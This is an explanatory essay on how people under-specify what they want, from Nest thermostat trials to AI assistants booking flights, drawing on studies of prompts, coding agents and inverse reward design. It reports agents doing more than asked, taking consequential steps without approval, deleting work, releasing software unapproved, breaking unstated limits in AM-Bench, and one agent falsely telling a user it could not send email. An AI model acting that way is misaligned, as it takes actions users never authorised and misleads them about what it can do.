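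Nest Labs first reported on the service in its white paper *Seasonal Savings* (2013), after a trial with volunteer product testers. Independent evaluators then studied two larger deployments for Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017). They compared thermostat owners whom Nest had invited to use the service with a randomly assigned control group that it had not invited.

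| | Nest's trial, March 2013 | Oregon, summer 2016 | Oregon, winter 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | Not reported | 80% | 78% |
| Stopped the service | 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Adjusted or overrode its settings | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Were less comfortable | 9% | About a third | About a third |
| Reduction in running time | 5–10% | 0.8% | 4.75% |

The Oregon figures for overrides and comfort come from surveys that only 5% to 7% of participants answered, so people with complaints may be over-represented. Nest's survey reached half of its participants, but they were enthusiasts. The 29% figure comes from thermostat records and includes only people who changed the temperature while the service was adjusting it. Nest calculated that these changes reduced the possible savings by about a quarter. The winter saving in Oregon is better supported than any of the answers about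 comfort because it comes from a randomised comparison of about 15,000 thermostats.

An acceptance rate of about 80% may overstate approval, because accepting took only a moment. The easier it is to accept a suggestion, the less an acceptance shows about how much someone wants it. More than a fifth of the Oregon participants who answered the survey did not remember turning the service on, and someone else in the home may have accepted for some of them. Refusals were no more deliberate, since over half of the people recorded as declining did not remember doing so. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), a study of thermostat settings during an emergency in Michigan, raises a related concern that smart thermostats may make it easier to comply with a request to save energy than conventional ones do.

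The service depends on people not noticing small changes. Google's *Improve energy savings with your Nest thermostat* says most people can't tell a room at 70°F from one at 69°F the next day. But daily changes too small to notice can still leave a house noticeably cooler after three weeks, and over half of the Oregon respondents who remembered signing up did notice a difference. Of those who noticed one in winter, 79% overrode at least some of the settings.

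The third of respondents who were less comfortable had not necessarily mis-specified their preference by signing up. More than 80% of respondents had joined to lower their bills, and many may have thought the savings worth a slightly cooler house. In winter, 75% were satisfied with the service. But over 90% were satisfied with the Nest itself, and some people who accepted an offer of small, painless adjustments would probably have declined one that mentioned a one-in-three chance of being less comfortable. ThermoCoach's email at least included a prediction about comfort beside each saving.

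Seasonal Savings treats a user's correction as a sign that its change was too large. Nest's *What is Seasonal Savings* gives the example of a user who turns the heating back up after the service has lowered it by 1.5°C. The service then makes subtler changes next time. This is more cautious than adopting the new temperature outright, but the service still cannot distinguish someone who dislikes the schedule from someone who has just come in from the snow. If nobody corrects the new settings, they carry over to the next season, leaving the household with a schedule that nobody in it wrote and some don't remember agreeing to.

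By 2020, ecobee and Resideo were offering similar services, according to Energy Trust of Oregon (2020). A later Energy Trust pilot covered thermostats from several manufacturers but did not ask customers how comfortable they were. The evaluators instead estimated comfort from the earlier Seasonal Savings surveys and from the share of people who opted out. Opt-outs are a poor substitute for asking, because in the Oregon trials fewer than 5% of participants left the service, while about a third of survey respondents who remembered joining were less comfortable with it.

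## How instructions to AI assistants fall short

A thermostat accepts only times and temperatures, while an AI assistant accepts anything its user can put into words and may act on it by searching, editing files or spending money. The assistant's specification also has more parts: the request, standing instructions the user writes once for all later tasks, memories the assistant has stored from earlier conversations, and permissions that determine what it may do on the user's behalf. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three permission designs, in which the user approves every action, writes rules in advance, or lets a model decide which actions need approval.

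### Four ways to get the wrong flight

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, and it buys a ticket for £60. She wants to take a suitcase, which costs another £50 and brings the total to £110. A different airline would have charged £85 for the flight and suitcase together, so she would have saved £25 if she had mentioned the suitcase in her request.

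Her request could also be complete and still produce the wrong flight. A year ago she told the assistant always to book from London, but she has since moved to Manchester. The assistant follows the outdated instruction and searches only London airports. A stored memory can cause the same error, and because the assistant wrote it, she may never have read it. Assistants can also err by discarding old information too readily. *STALE* (2026), which uses 400 invented cases to test whether AI agents notice outdated memories, warns that a wrong update may lead an assistant to override preferences the user still has.

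A false belief about the assistant causes a different failure. A user may think that it compares every airline, when its search tool leaves out one that sells tickets only on its own website. If she had known, she would have asked it to check that website too. Like someone who thinks a thermostat is a valve, she chose her instruction expecting a result that the system wasn't going to produce. The assistant may even cause the false belief itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of users' accounts collected from Reddit, quotes one user whose agent said it could not email anyone, although it had a connection to Gmail.

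Finally, she may have forgotten a permission. Last month she let the assistant pay for groceries with her saved card, and the permission covers all purchases. She expected to choose from a few flights, but the permission let the assistant buy a non-refundable ticket before she could notice the missing suitcase or the wrong airport. If she remembers the permission, she can probably withdraw it for next time, since *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of five commercial agents, found that most let users change permissions later.

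In all four cases she could have given the assistant a better specification. If she had written "with a suitcase" and the assistant had ignored it, that would have been an execution failure, like a thermostat's radio failing. A thermostat's manual is usually enough to tell whether the specification or the execution was at fault. No manual defines what an assistant should do with the word "cheapest", so researchers have to check whether the user supplied the missing detail anywhere.

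### Wishes that the request leaves out

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt does no harm if the assistant guesses it correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers used automatic checks to test answers from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 against all 20. On average, answers met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

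In 41.1% of cases, however, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The other 58.9% includes requirements that a model met 95% of the time, for example, so it is not a failure rate. The models were best at guessing requirements about format, where they reached the 98% level in 70.7% of cases. They reached it in 22.9% of cases for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning about the weather. The suitcase is one of these, since many people flying to Lisbon for a weekend don't take one.

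Longer instructions do not fully solve the problem. As researchers added requirements to a prompt, the models' accuracy in meeting the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. A user who adds a detail to prevent one mistake may therefore cause another, although newer models may handle long lists better.

Yang and colleagues studied prompts that software developers write for many users. They consider omissions less serious for end users, who can keep trying until they get one satisfactory answer. That is reasonable for a task like writing a product description, but someone whose assistant buys non-refundable tickets gets only one try.

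*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on travel planning. GPT-4o played simulated users, each with a set of preferences about flights, hotels and other parts of a trip. The simulated user revealed a preference only when the tested model asked about it or the conversation stalled, and then only as a hint. For example, a user who wanted a direct flight might say that their schedule was always packed. Across 11 models, answers satisfied all of a user's preferences only 20% of the time on average, and even the best models uncovered less than 30% of the preferences by asking.

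Those results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the users. Most real travellers would say yes if asked whether they wanted a direct flight. The researchers also deliberately corrupted some of the search results, so not every wrong answer came from a misunderstood preference. GPT-4o chose a suitable option 36.1% of the time when it could recommend only one for each part of a trip, and its list included a suitable option 72.5% of the time when it could recommend several.

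Real people leave out details that matter to them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had rewritten after seeing an answer. In 176 of them (87%), the last version contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a place. The 87% covers only the questions the researchers rewrote, not all the questions they asked. They may also have learned from the first answer what they needed to ask.

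Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in questions from existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three research agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. Answers to the less detailed questions met the original need significantly less well. Where the researchers could check citations, they supported the claims about as well as in answers to the original questions. A reader can therefore receive a well-sourced report that answers a slightly different question, and checking the sources will not reveal the mistake.

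### Details that the model had but did not use

People often add the missing detail a few messages later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this using 600 complete instructions from benchmarks in coding, arithmetic and four other areas. The benchmarks also provided a way to score the answers. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task in each message.

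The 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on coding. But when a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. In the conversations, a model also received every piece unless it solved the task first. Most of the loss therefore came from how the models used the information they had. They tended to guess the missing details, answer too early, and then rely on that answer.

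Results also depended heavily on chance. When a model received the same instruction in pieces, its good runs scored about 50 points higher on average than its bad ones, so a request that worked once may not work again.

Some of this loss still counts as the user's under the definition of a user's shortfall, because they could have put the whole request in one message. That is hardly fair to someone who is still working out what they want, but a user who does know can restate the whole request before the assistant acts. On four of the tasks, a final message repeating every piece raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway to the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions.

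Newer models still have this problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the loss depended on the model and the task. Models that scored higher with complete instructions did not necessarily hold up better when the instructions came in pieces. To test whether the models' own earlier replies had misled them, the researchers replaced those replies with "Acknowledged" and had each model write its last answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, so the earlier replies seem to explain a small part of the loss, though they mattered much more in some conversations.

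Access to search does not remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 5.4 points on F1 even though it could retrieve documents. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one.

Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) wrote scripts in which users revealed details, revised them and moved on to related tasks, always ending with the original benchmark problem. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on a coding benchmark, where DeepSeek V3.2's score did not fall. A model makes this kind of mistake when it keeps searching from London after the user has said "sorry, Manchester".

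Simulated users are an uncertain guide to how often any of this happens. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. Tests that let the simulator speak freely may therefore understate how often users omit information, while Laban's and Qian's simulators, which had to withhold information, could easily overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

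### What users of coding agents complain about

The best evidence from real users comes from programmers, because some of them publish their conversations with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and looked for places where the developer objected to what the agent had done. A language model found 16,118 such breakdowns and labelled their causes:

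| Cause | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log does not show the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 9.5% |

The remaining causes were less common, and a breakdown could have more than one. In a typical omission, a developer asked for pagination and meant pages to click through, but the agent built a page that loaded more items as the reader scrolled.

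By these labels, agents ignored clear instructions more than twice as often as developers gave incomplete ones, but this ranking is uncertain. The labels for causes agreed with the experts' final judgement only 72% of the time, and if all the breakdowns with no visible cause were really omissions, omissions would account for about 42% of breakdowns. Developers may also object more readily when an agent ignores them than when they notice that they forgot to mention something, in which case they may just send another request.

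By these figures, about one breakdown for every eight sessions was blamed on an incomplete instruction. This counts only visible complaints, so it leaves out developers who quietly fixed the code themselves.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in its sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Tang and colleagues, who drew part of their sample from an earlier release of the same dataset, found only about five breakdowns per 100 messages among agents that run in a terminal. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted. Baumann and colleagues included every correction, rejection and report of a failure. Tang and colleagues grouped messages about the same problem into one breakdown, then discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not clearly support them.

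A correction can be justified even when the original request was not a mistake. A developer may write a rough request on purpose, look at the result, and then ask for changes, just as a household may schedule its heating for eight and plan to override it on early days. Baumann and colleagues' sessions are consistent with this, since a language model rated 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success despite the corrections.

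Asking people to recall past failures misses many of them. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, and only 36 described a specific failure in how it had handled the task. When the same people read descriptions of particular failures, they recognised many more. They also rated the most serious kinds as the hardest to notice, so users probably don't complain about some of the mistakes that matter most.

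### Limits that nobody stated

Reddit users also complained about permissions. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified, 7.5% involved work outside the task and 4.2% involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking. These percentages reflect what people chose to post about, and the failures that survey participants had experienced most were not the ones reported most on Reddit.

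Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested unstated limits directly. They built 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access rights on a directory, and wrote one complete version of each and six versions with something vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version using four different agent programs, which supply a model with tools and carry out its actions. The complete version defined success throughout:

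| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most runs visibly failed when the instructions left out the goal. Agents that weren't given the limits finished as often as before, but they broke a rule in every run they finished, and a user who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed.

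The zero is partly a product of the design, because the researchers supplied tools that broke the rules and then judged the agents by rules the agents had never received. The test shows what can happen when a user forgets to state a limit, but it doesn't measure how often users forget. The 98.7% in the top row is more encouraging, since agents nearly always respected limits that the task stated clearly. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that ignored instructions were the largest known cause of breakdowns, because they counted shares of breakdowns, not of instructions. A developer in a long session may give dozens of instructions that an agent must keep following.

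*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey to study software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether they had allowed it. The traveller had allowed her assistant to use her card, but she had not asked it to buy a ticket before she had seen the options.

### No general error rate

No study gives a general rate at which people mis-specify what they want from AI assistants. The available percentages measure different things:

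| Source | Where the intended result came from | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Requirements that the researchers listed | Unstated requirements that models met at least 98% of the time | 41% |
| Qian and colleagues | Preferences of simulated users | Answers that satisfied all of them | 20% |
| Laban and colleagues | Benchmark tasks | Average loss when the user reveals a task in pieces | 39% |
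| Wen and colleagues | Three researchers' rewritten questions | Rewritten questions that added information | 87% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections | Breakdowns blamed on an incomplete instruction | 15% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers' reactions | Prompts followed by pushback | 46% |

Estimating how often requests fall short in general would require a sample of ordinary requests, a record of what each person wanted, and a test of whether a different request would have produced a better result. The studies of Facebook settings came close to this by asking people about their own posts and photos, but a privacy setting has only a few alternatives, while a request has an unlimited number. The studies of real conversations also involved mostly programmers and researchers, who may write more careful requests than other people or attempt harder tasks.

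### Specialists and reward functions

Before people instructed AI systems in ordinary language, specialists had similar trouble expressing what they wanted in numbers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A rule called the reward function scores what the system does at each step.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to go through a door. The robot gets 1 point for every second it spends beside the door and 10 points for going through, which ends the run. The robot learns to wait, because in a run of up to 60 seconds it gets nearly 60 points for waiting beside the door and only about 10 for going straight through. Each number looks sensible on its own, since going through is worth ten times as much as a second of waiting.

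Serena Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that even people trained in reinforcement learning wrote reward functions that missed the stated task. Trial and error, their usual method, does little to prevent this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight publications whose authors described their process, the researchers had adjusted the reward function this way until the car drove satisfactorily. This method checks only the situations that come up during testing. *Inverse Reward Design* points out that designers tend to think of particular training scenarios, and that the same reward may lead to bad behaviour on a kind of terrain they did not consider.

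Technical skill and an exact language are not enough to prevent mis-specification. Asking a language model for a flight is easier in one respect than designing a reward function, because the model can already predict roughly what people want from flights, whereas a reward function contains only what its designer put into it.

### Assistants compared with thermostats

Users can tell an AI assistant some preferences that they can't enter through a conventional interface. An ordinary thermostat has no setting for "half an hour before the first of us gets back", but an assistant can carry out that instruction if it knows where the family is and can control the heating. An assistant can also ask what the user meant, although Claude Code did so in only about 3% of turns in Baumann and colleagues' data.

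Like a factory schedule, an assistant's guesses about unstated wishes are chosen by somebody else and suit many people. Unlike a factory schedule, they can change without the user touching anything, so a request that relied on a guess can stop working after months of success. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones.

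Repetition helps thermostat users more than it helps users of AI assistants. A family that comes home to a cold house on Monday can fix the schedule before Tuesday, and a thermostat can compare hundreds of evenings. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon may make that trip once in ten years, so neither she nor the assistant can learn much from the last time. People also notice at once that a room is cold, whereas checking a long report from an assistant may take as much knowledge as writing it.

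The largest difference may be in what people can undo. A wrong temperature setting causes an uncomfortable hour and wastes a little gas. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, only 11 of the 16,118 breakdowns did damage that was hard to reverse, but those included deleted work and software released without the developer's approval. Programmers are also better protected than most users, because they can usually restore earlier versions of their files, whereas an airline may not refund a ticket that an assistant bought by mistake.

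How much a user needs to specify depends on what the assistant may do before anyone checks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cheapest flight is unsuitable. If the assistant shows the flight before buying it, a wrong choice wastes a minute, worth perhaps £1, so the average loss is 10p. If it buys a non-refundable £60 ticket at once, the average loss is £6. A short request that is sensible in the first case is careless in the second, and the user may have forgotten that the assistant has permission to buy without asking.

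## How an assistant can find out what its user wants

From the request "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday", an assistant can learn a good deal about what its user wants, but not whether she would spend a night in an airport to save money. The assistant can take the request literally and book the lowest fare, or it can treat the request as evidence and infer which preferences would lead someone to make it. Robotics researchers have expressed the second approach as a formula, and the same reasoning can help determine when an assistant should ask instead of guessing.

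### An instruction as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which she forgot to penalise, and if it takes her function literally, it may drive into the lava. A function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so Alice had no reason to prefer one function over the other, and her choice is not evidence that she wants the robot to cross lava.

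The robot's inference combines how common each goal is with how likely someone who has that goal would be to give this instruction:

P(u | s, M) ∝ P(u) × P(s | u, M)

P(s | u, M) = exp(β × u(g(s))) / Σ exp(β × u(g(s′)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | A goal the user might have, expressed as the value they put on each outcome |
| s | The instruction they gave |
| M | The setting they had in mind when they gave it |
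| P(u) | How probable that goal was before they said anything |
| g(s) | What they expected the system to do with s in that setting |
| β | How reliably they pick instructions that serve their goal |
| Σ | A sum over every instruction s′ they could have given |

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system works out the right-hand side of the first line for every goal on its list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The second line means that people usually, but not always, choose instructions they expect to work well. If β is zero, they choose at random, and when β is large, they nearly always choose the best instruction available. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot acts as though it had watched β demonstrations of the right behaviour in the setting Alice had in mind.

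Suppose that 30% of travellers would refuse an overnight wait between flights and the other 70% don't mind one. A wait costs those who would refuse it £100 in misery and hotel bills, after allowing for the cheaper fare. Avoiding the wait costs the others £40 in needless fare. The user can say "cheapest" or "cheapest without an overnight wait", and β is 0.02 per pound, which makes her about 2.7 times as likely to choose an instruction whose result is £50 better for her. The conclusion then depends on which flights she was picturing:

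| Flights she had in mind | Says "cheapest" if she doesn't mind a wait | Says "cheapest" if she would refuse one | Chance that she would refuse one, given that she said "cheapest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flights only | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Some with an overnight wait | 69% | 12% | 7% |

If she was thinking only of direct flights, both instructions would have got her the same ticket, so the assistant can't infer from her choice how she feels about overnight waits. But if she knew that some of the cheap flights involved a night in Madrid, her silence about it is fairly strong evidence that she doesn't mind.

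People interpret one another in much the same way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that the rest are not, because a speaker who meant all would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners interpret a phrase by considering what else the speaker could have said.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The map on which the designer had supposedly tried out the reward was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Lava covered 5% of the map on which they then tested the robot. A robot that used the inference avoided the lava reliably in the simple versions. Even without a category for lava, it did better than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier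 sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had only the classifier's labels to work from, which made its uncertainty harder to estimate. The researchers drew the reward functions at random or wrote them themselves, without involving real designers. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works for designers who err in the way the formula assumes, but not how many designers do.

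From the inference, the robot learns only what it doesn't know. To stay out of the lava, it also had to plan cautiously, by choosing the route that did best under the worst of the goals it still considered plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In the flight example, an assistant that plans for the worst case will always pay extra to avoid the overnight wait, because paying unnecessarily costs the traveller at most £40, while booking a wait she would refuse costs her £100. If there is only a 7% chance that she would refuse the wait, this caution loses her £37 on average, while booking the cheapest flight would lose her £7.

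### When the model of the user is wrong

The formula requires a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes the robot knows the reward the designer wrote, the alternatives she could have written, and how it would behave under each. Only her true goal is unknown. This is reasonable for an engineer, because she can give the robot the maps she tested it on. But a traveller gives her assistant no record of the flights she was picturing, so the assistant has to guess M as well as u. The table above shows how much depends on that guess.

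The true goal also has to be among those the assistant considers. If the assistant considers only the fare and the overnight wait, but the traveller cares most about her suitcase, every goal it considers is wrong. It will still divide all the probability among those goals, and may become very confident in one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or something close to it.

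People with false beliefs about a system cause a subtler problem. Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve may set it to 80°F to heat a cold room faster, although they want the room at 68°F. The formula can handle this, because g(s) represents what the user expects the system to do, not what it actually does. But the system's model of the user has to include the false belief. If the model assumes that everyone understands thermostats, the system will infer that this person likes a very hot room, and will become more confident of it each evening they do this.

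Repeated instructions are also weaker evidence than they seem because users often copy them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each setting and the robot combines them, assuming that, given her true goal, she chose each one independently of the others. Suppose the traveller says "cheapest" for two trips, with overnight flights in view both times. If she considered each request separately, the chance that she would refuse an overnight wait falls from 30% to 7% after the first request and to about 1% after the second. If she pasted the second request from the first, the chance should stay at 7%. Nearly all standing instructions and saved prompts are repeated by copying.

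More generally, the formula treats errors as random slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse, but forgetting doesn't work this way. A person who never thinks about luggage when booking will leave it out every time, however much it matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors like this, and tests with real people, to later work. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main use of what their robot had learned about its own uncertainty.

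### When a question is worth its cost

Take the traveller who had only direct flights in mind, so that there is still a 30% chance that she would refuse an overnight wait. The assistant can book either flight, or ask her first. Suppose that her answer is right 90% of the time, since she may misread the question or reply without thinking:

| What the assistant does | Loss if she doesn't mind a wait (70%) | Loss if she would refuse one (30%) | Average loss |
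|---|---|---|---|
| Books the cheapest flight | £0 | £100 | £30 |
| Books the cheapest flight without a wait | £40 | £0 | £28 |
| Asks, then does as she answers | £4 | £10 | £5.80 |

The better guess is to avoid the overnight wait, even though she probably wouldn't mind one, because the less likely mistake is so much worse. That guess loses £28 on average. A perfectly reliable answer would remove the whole loss, so no question about the wait can be worth more than £28 to her. With answers that are right nine times in ten, asking is worth:

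28 − 5.80 = £22.20.

The assistant should ask if the loss from interrupting her is smaller than that, which it almost certainly is. The average loss after asking is 58 × (1 − a), where a is the share of answers that are right and 58 is the sum of the two guesses' losses. If less than about 52% of answers are right, asking doesn't reduce the loss, and the assistant might as well guess.

A question can also be nearly useless, even when the assistant is very unsure, if the answer wouldn't change what it does. An assistant may have no idea whether its user prefers morning or evening flights, but if Friday's only flight leaves at noon, it has no reason to ask. Asking whenever a request is ambiguous would therefore produce many useless questions, because almost every request is ambiguous in some respect and most of the ambiguities make no difference.

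Suppose the assistant wrongly assumes that the traveller knew about the overnight flights. It puts the chance that she would refuse one at 7% and, by the same arithmetic, values the question at only about £2.50. If it puts the cost of an interruption at £3, it will book the cheapest flight without asking. That will lose her £30 on average, whereas asking would have cost her £8.80, including the interruption. The mistaken assumption hardly makes the assistant's guess any worse, but it does harm by making the assistant underestimate the chance that the guess is wrong, so it doesn't ask.

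Whether to ask also depends on how long the answer will take. If the request arrives just before she goes to bed and the fare will rise by £25 overnight, waiting for her answer costs more than the answer is worth. The assistant should look for something it can do now and undo later, such as booking a ticket that she can cancel in the morning.

### Options, trials and corrections

Asking a direct question is only one way to find out. The assistant could show her both flights, with their prices and waiting times, and let her pick. People often judge a concrete choice better than an abstract question, so suppose that she picks correctly 95% of the time. Or the assistant could book a changeable ticket and see whether she objects. Suppose that she notices a wrong ticket 80% of the time and that changing it costs £5:

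| Method | Average loss on this booking | What can mislead the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | £28 | No evidence beyond the request |
| Ask | £5.80 | Careless answers, or a question that misses the point |
| Show both flights | £2.90 | Options that leave out what she wants, or steer her |
| Book a changeable ticket | £7.20 | Mistakes that she doesn't notice |
| Learn from her corrections | £28 the first time, less later | Corrections with several possible reasons |

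These losses leave out the user's time, and comparing flights takes longer than answering yes or no. The assumptions are invented, and small changes to them can change how the methods rank. If she notices a wrong ticket only half the time, the average loss from the changeable ticket rises to about £16. Being able to change the ticket also means the cheapest flight is now the better first guess, because its worst outcome no longer costs £100 every time.

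A trial works best when the user will notice a mistake quickly and can reverse it, as with a room that is too cold. If a report answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, they can ask for another but may never realise they need it. The user will quickly notice a mistaken email to the whole company but can't undo it.

Corrections take no extra effort from users, who would have made them anyway. But someone who deletes a paragraph from a drafted email may want shorter emails, may want shorter emails only to that recipient, or may have noticed a mistake in the paragraph. It is even harder to interpret the absence of a correction. When Facebook users planned to leave mistaken privacy settings alone, an assistant that learned from edits would have counted those settings as successes.

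The methods combine well. An assistant could guess from past corrections, show the guess beside one alternative, and ask an open question only if the user rejects both. ThermoCoach did something similar for heating and cooling by using its sensor data to offer a few schedules to choose from.

### Experiments with people and with simulated users

Users may be unable to say what they want because they lack perfect introspection, as *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) puts it. The paper proposes a method it calls generative active task elicitation, in which the language model asks the user free-form questions and uses the answers in later decisions. It compares this with two older methods. With ordinary prompting, the user has to think of everything and write it down. With active learning, the system picks examples and the user labels each one. A travel assistant might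 show ten flights, one after another, and ask whether the user would take each.

An open question such as "what would make you turn down a cheap flight?" can bring up the suitcase, which was not among the goals the assistant had considered. Ten labelled flights would do so only if the assistant had thought to vary the luggage allowance. This is the strongest argument for open questions, because the inverse-reward formula cannot by itself recover a goal that the assistant never considered. The paper concluded that asking users about their preferences interactively, in language, was a flexible and powerful way to personalise a model, and that it overcame many of the difficulties of prompts and examples. Models in 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the result is better evidence for the idea than for how well a current assistant would do.

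Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied the other main source of evidence, the edits users make to a model's drafts. Their system, meant for settings such as writing assistants, is designed to infer the preference behind those edits and apply it to the next draft. It beat the methods they compared it with on two tasks, but GPT-4 played the user, and they left tests with people for later. A simulated user probably edits more consistently than a real one, who may correct one draft carefully and send a similar one unread.

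*CollabLLM* (2025) did include people. Developers usually train language models to produce the best next reply. A clarifying question is a poor next reply because it gives the user nothing yet, so this training encourages a model to guess and answer at once. The researchers instead simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarded the model for replies that led to a better final result. On three kinds of task, including writing documents, the trained model performed 18.5% better on average than the comparison models, and language models acting as judges rated it 46.3% more interactive.

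In a study with 201 people, the new training raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, or about three minutes on a half-hour task. The time saving is the more informative result because one would expect the model's extra questions to slow people down. Presumably people spent less time fixing drafts based on a wrong guess.

Satisfaction is weaker evidence that people got what they wanted. Some people in Nest's trial preferred an old algorithm under a new name, and an attentive interviewer may likewise please people without improving the result. The model in *CollabLLM* offered suggestions as well as asking about intentions, so readers cannot tell how much the questions alone helped. Someone booking a flight at a bus stop may also find such questions more tiresome than participants in an experiment, who have set aside time to work with an assistant.

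### Tired users, leading options and private information

Each question takes the user about the same amount of time, but later answers may be worth less. Someone who has already answered six questions about a weekend trip may tap whichever reply is listed first. If only 60% of her answers are right by then, the question about the overnight wait is worth £4.80 instead of £22.20. An assistant should therefore ask its most valuable question first and drop the least valuable ones. It can leave a question about seats until the airline asks for a preference.

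Fatigue also gives assistants a reason to remember answers. A traveller who has said that she won't spend a night in an airport shouldn't have to repeat it for every trip. But remembered answers, like other standing instructions, can go out of date.

Options can mislead in a way that is difficult to detect afterwards. Suppose that the assistant marks the cheapest flight "recommended", and that the label persuades a quarter of the people who would otherwise refuse an overnight wait. Averaged over all travellers, this costs:

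0.3 × 0.25 × 100 = £7.50.

The assistant then records that these people chose an overnight flight over a daytime one. Next time it will be more confident that they don't mind waiting, even though the evidence came from its own label. An open question avoids this but is harder to answer. A simpler safeguard is to describe how each flight differs from the other, such as "£40 less, with nine hours in Madrid overnight", and leave out the recommendation.

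Whoever runs the assistant may also profit from steering its users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public commitment to optimise model responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue. This addresses deliberate steering, but not unintended steering, such as when a list that sorts flights by price leads people towards overnight waits.

An assistant with access to a user's calendar might not need to ask her what she wants. If she has a meeting in Lisbon early on Saturday, a flight that lands there at noon that day is useless to her, however cheap it is. The calendar is better evidence than most answers would be, and checking it takes none of her time. But she has to let the assistant read all her other appointments too, and those involve people who never agreed to it. When a question would be enough, asking it reveals much less, especially if the assistant asks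 for the limit and not the reason for it. For example, asking "Is an overnight wait acceptable?" lets the assistant choose the right ticket without her having to mention a medical condition.

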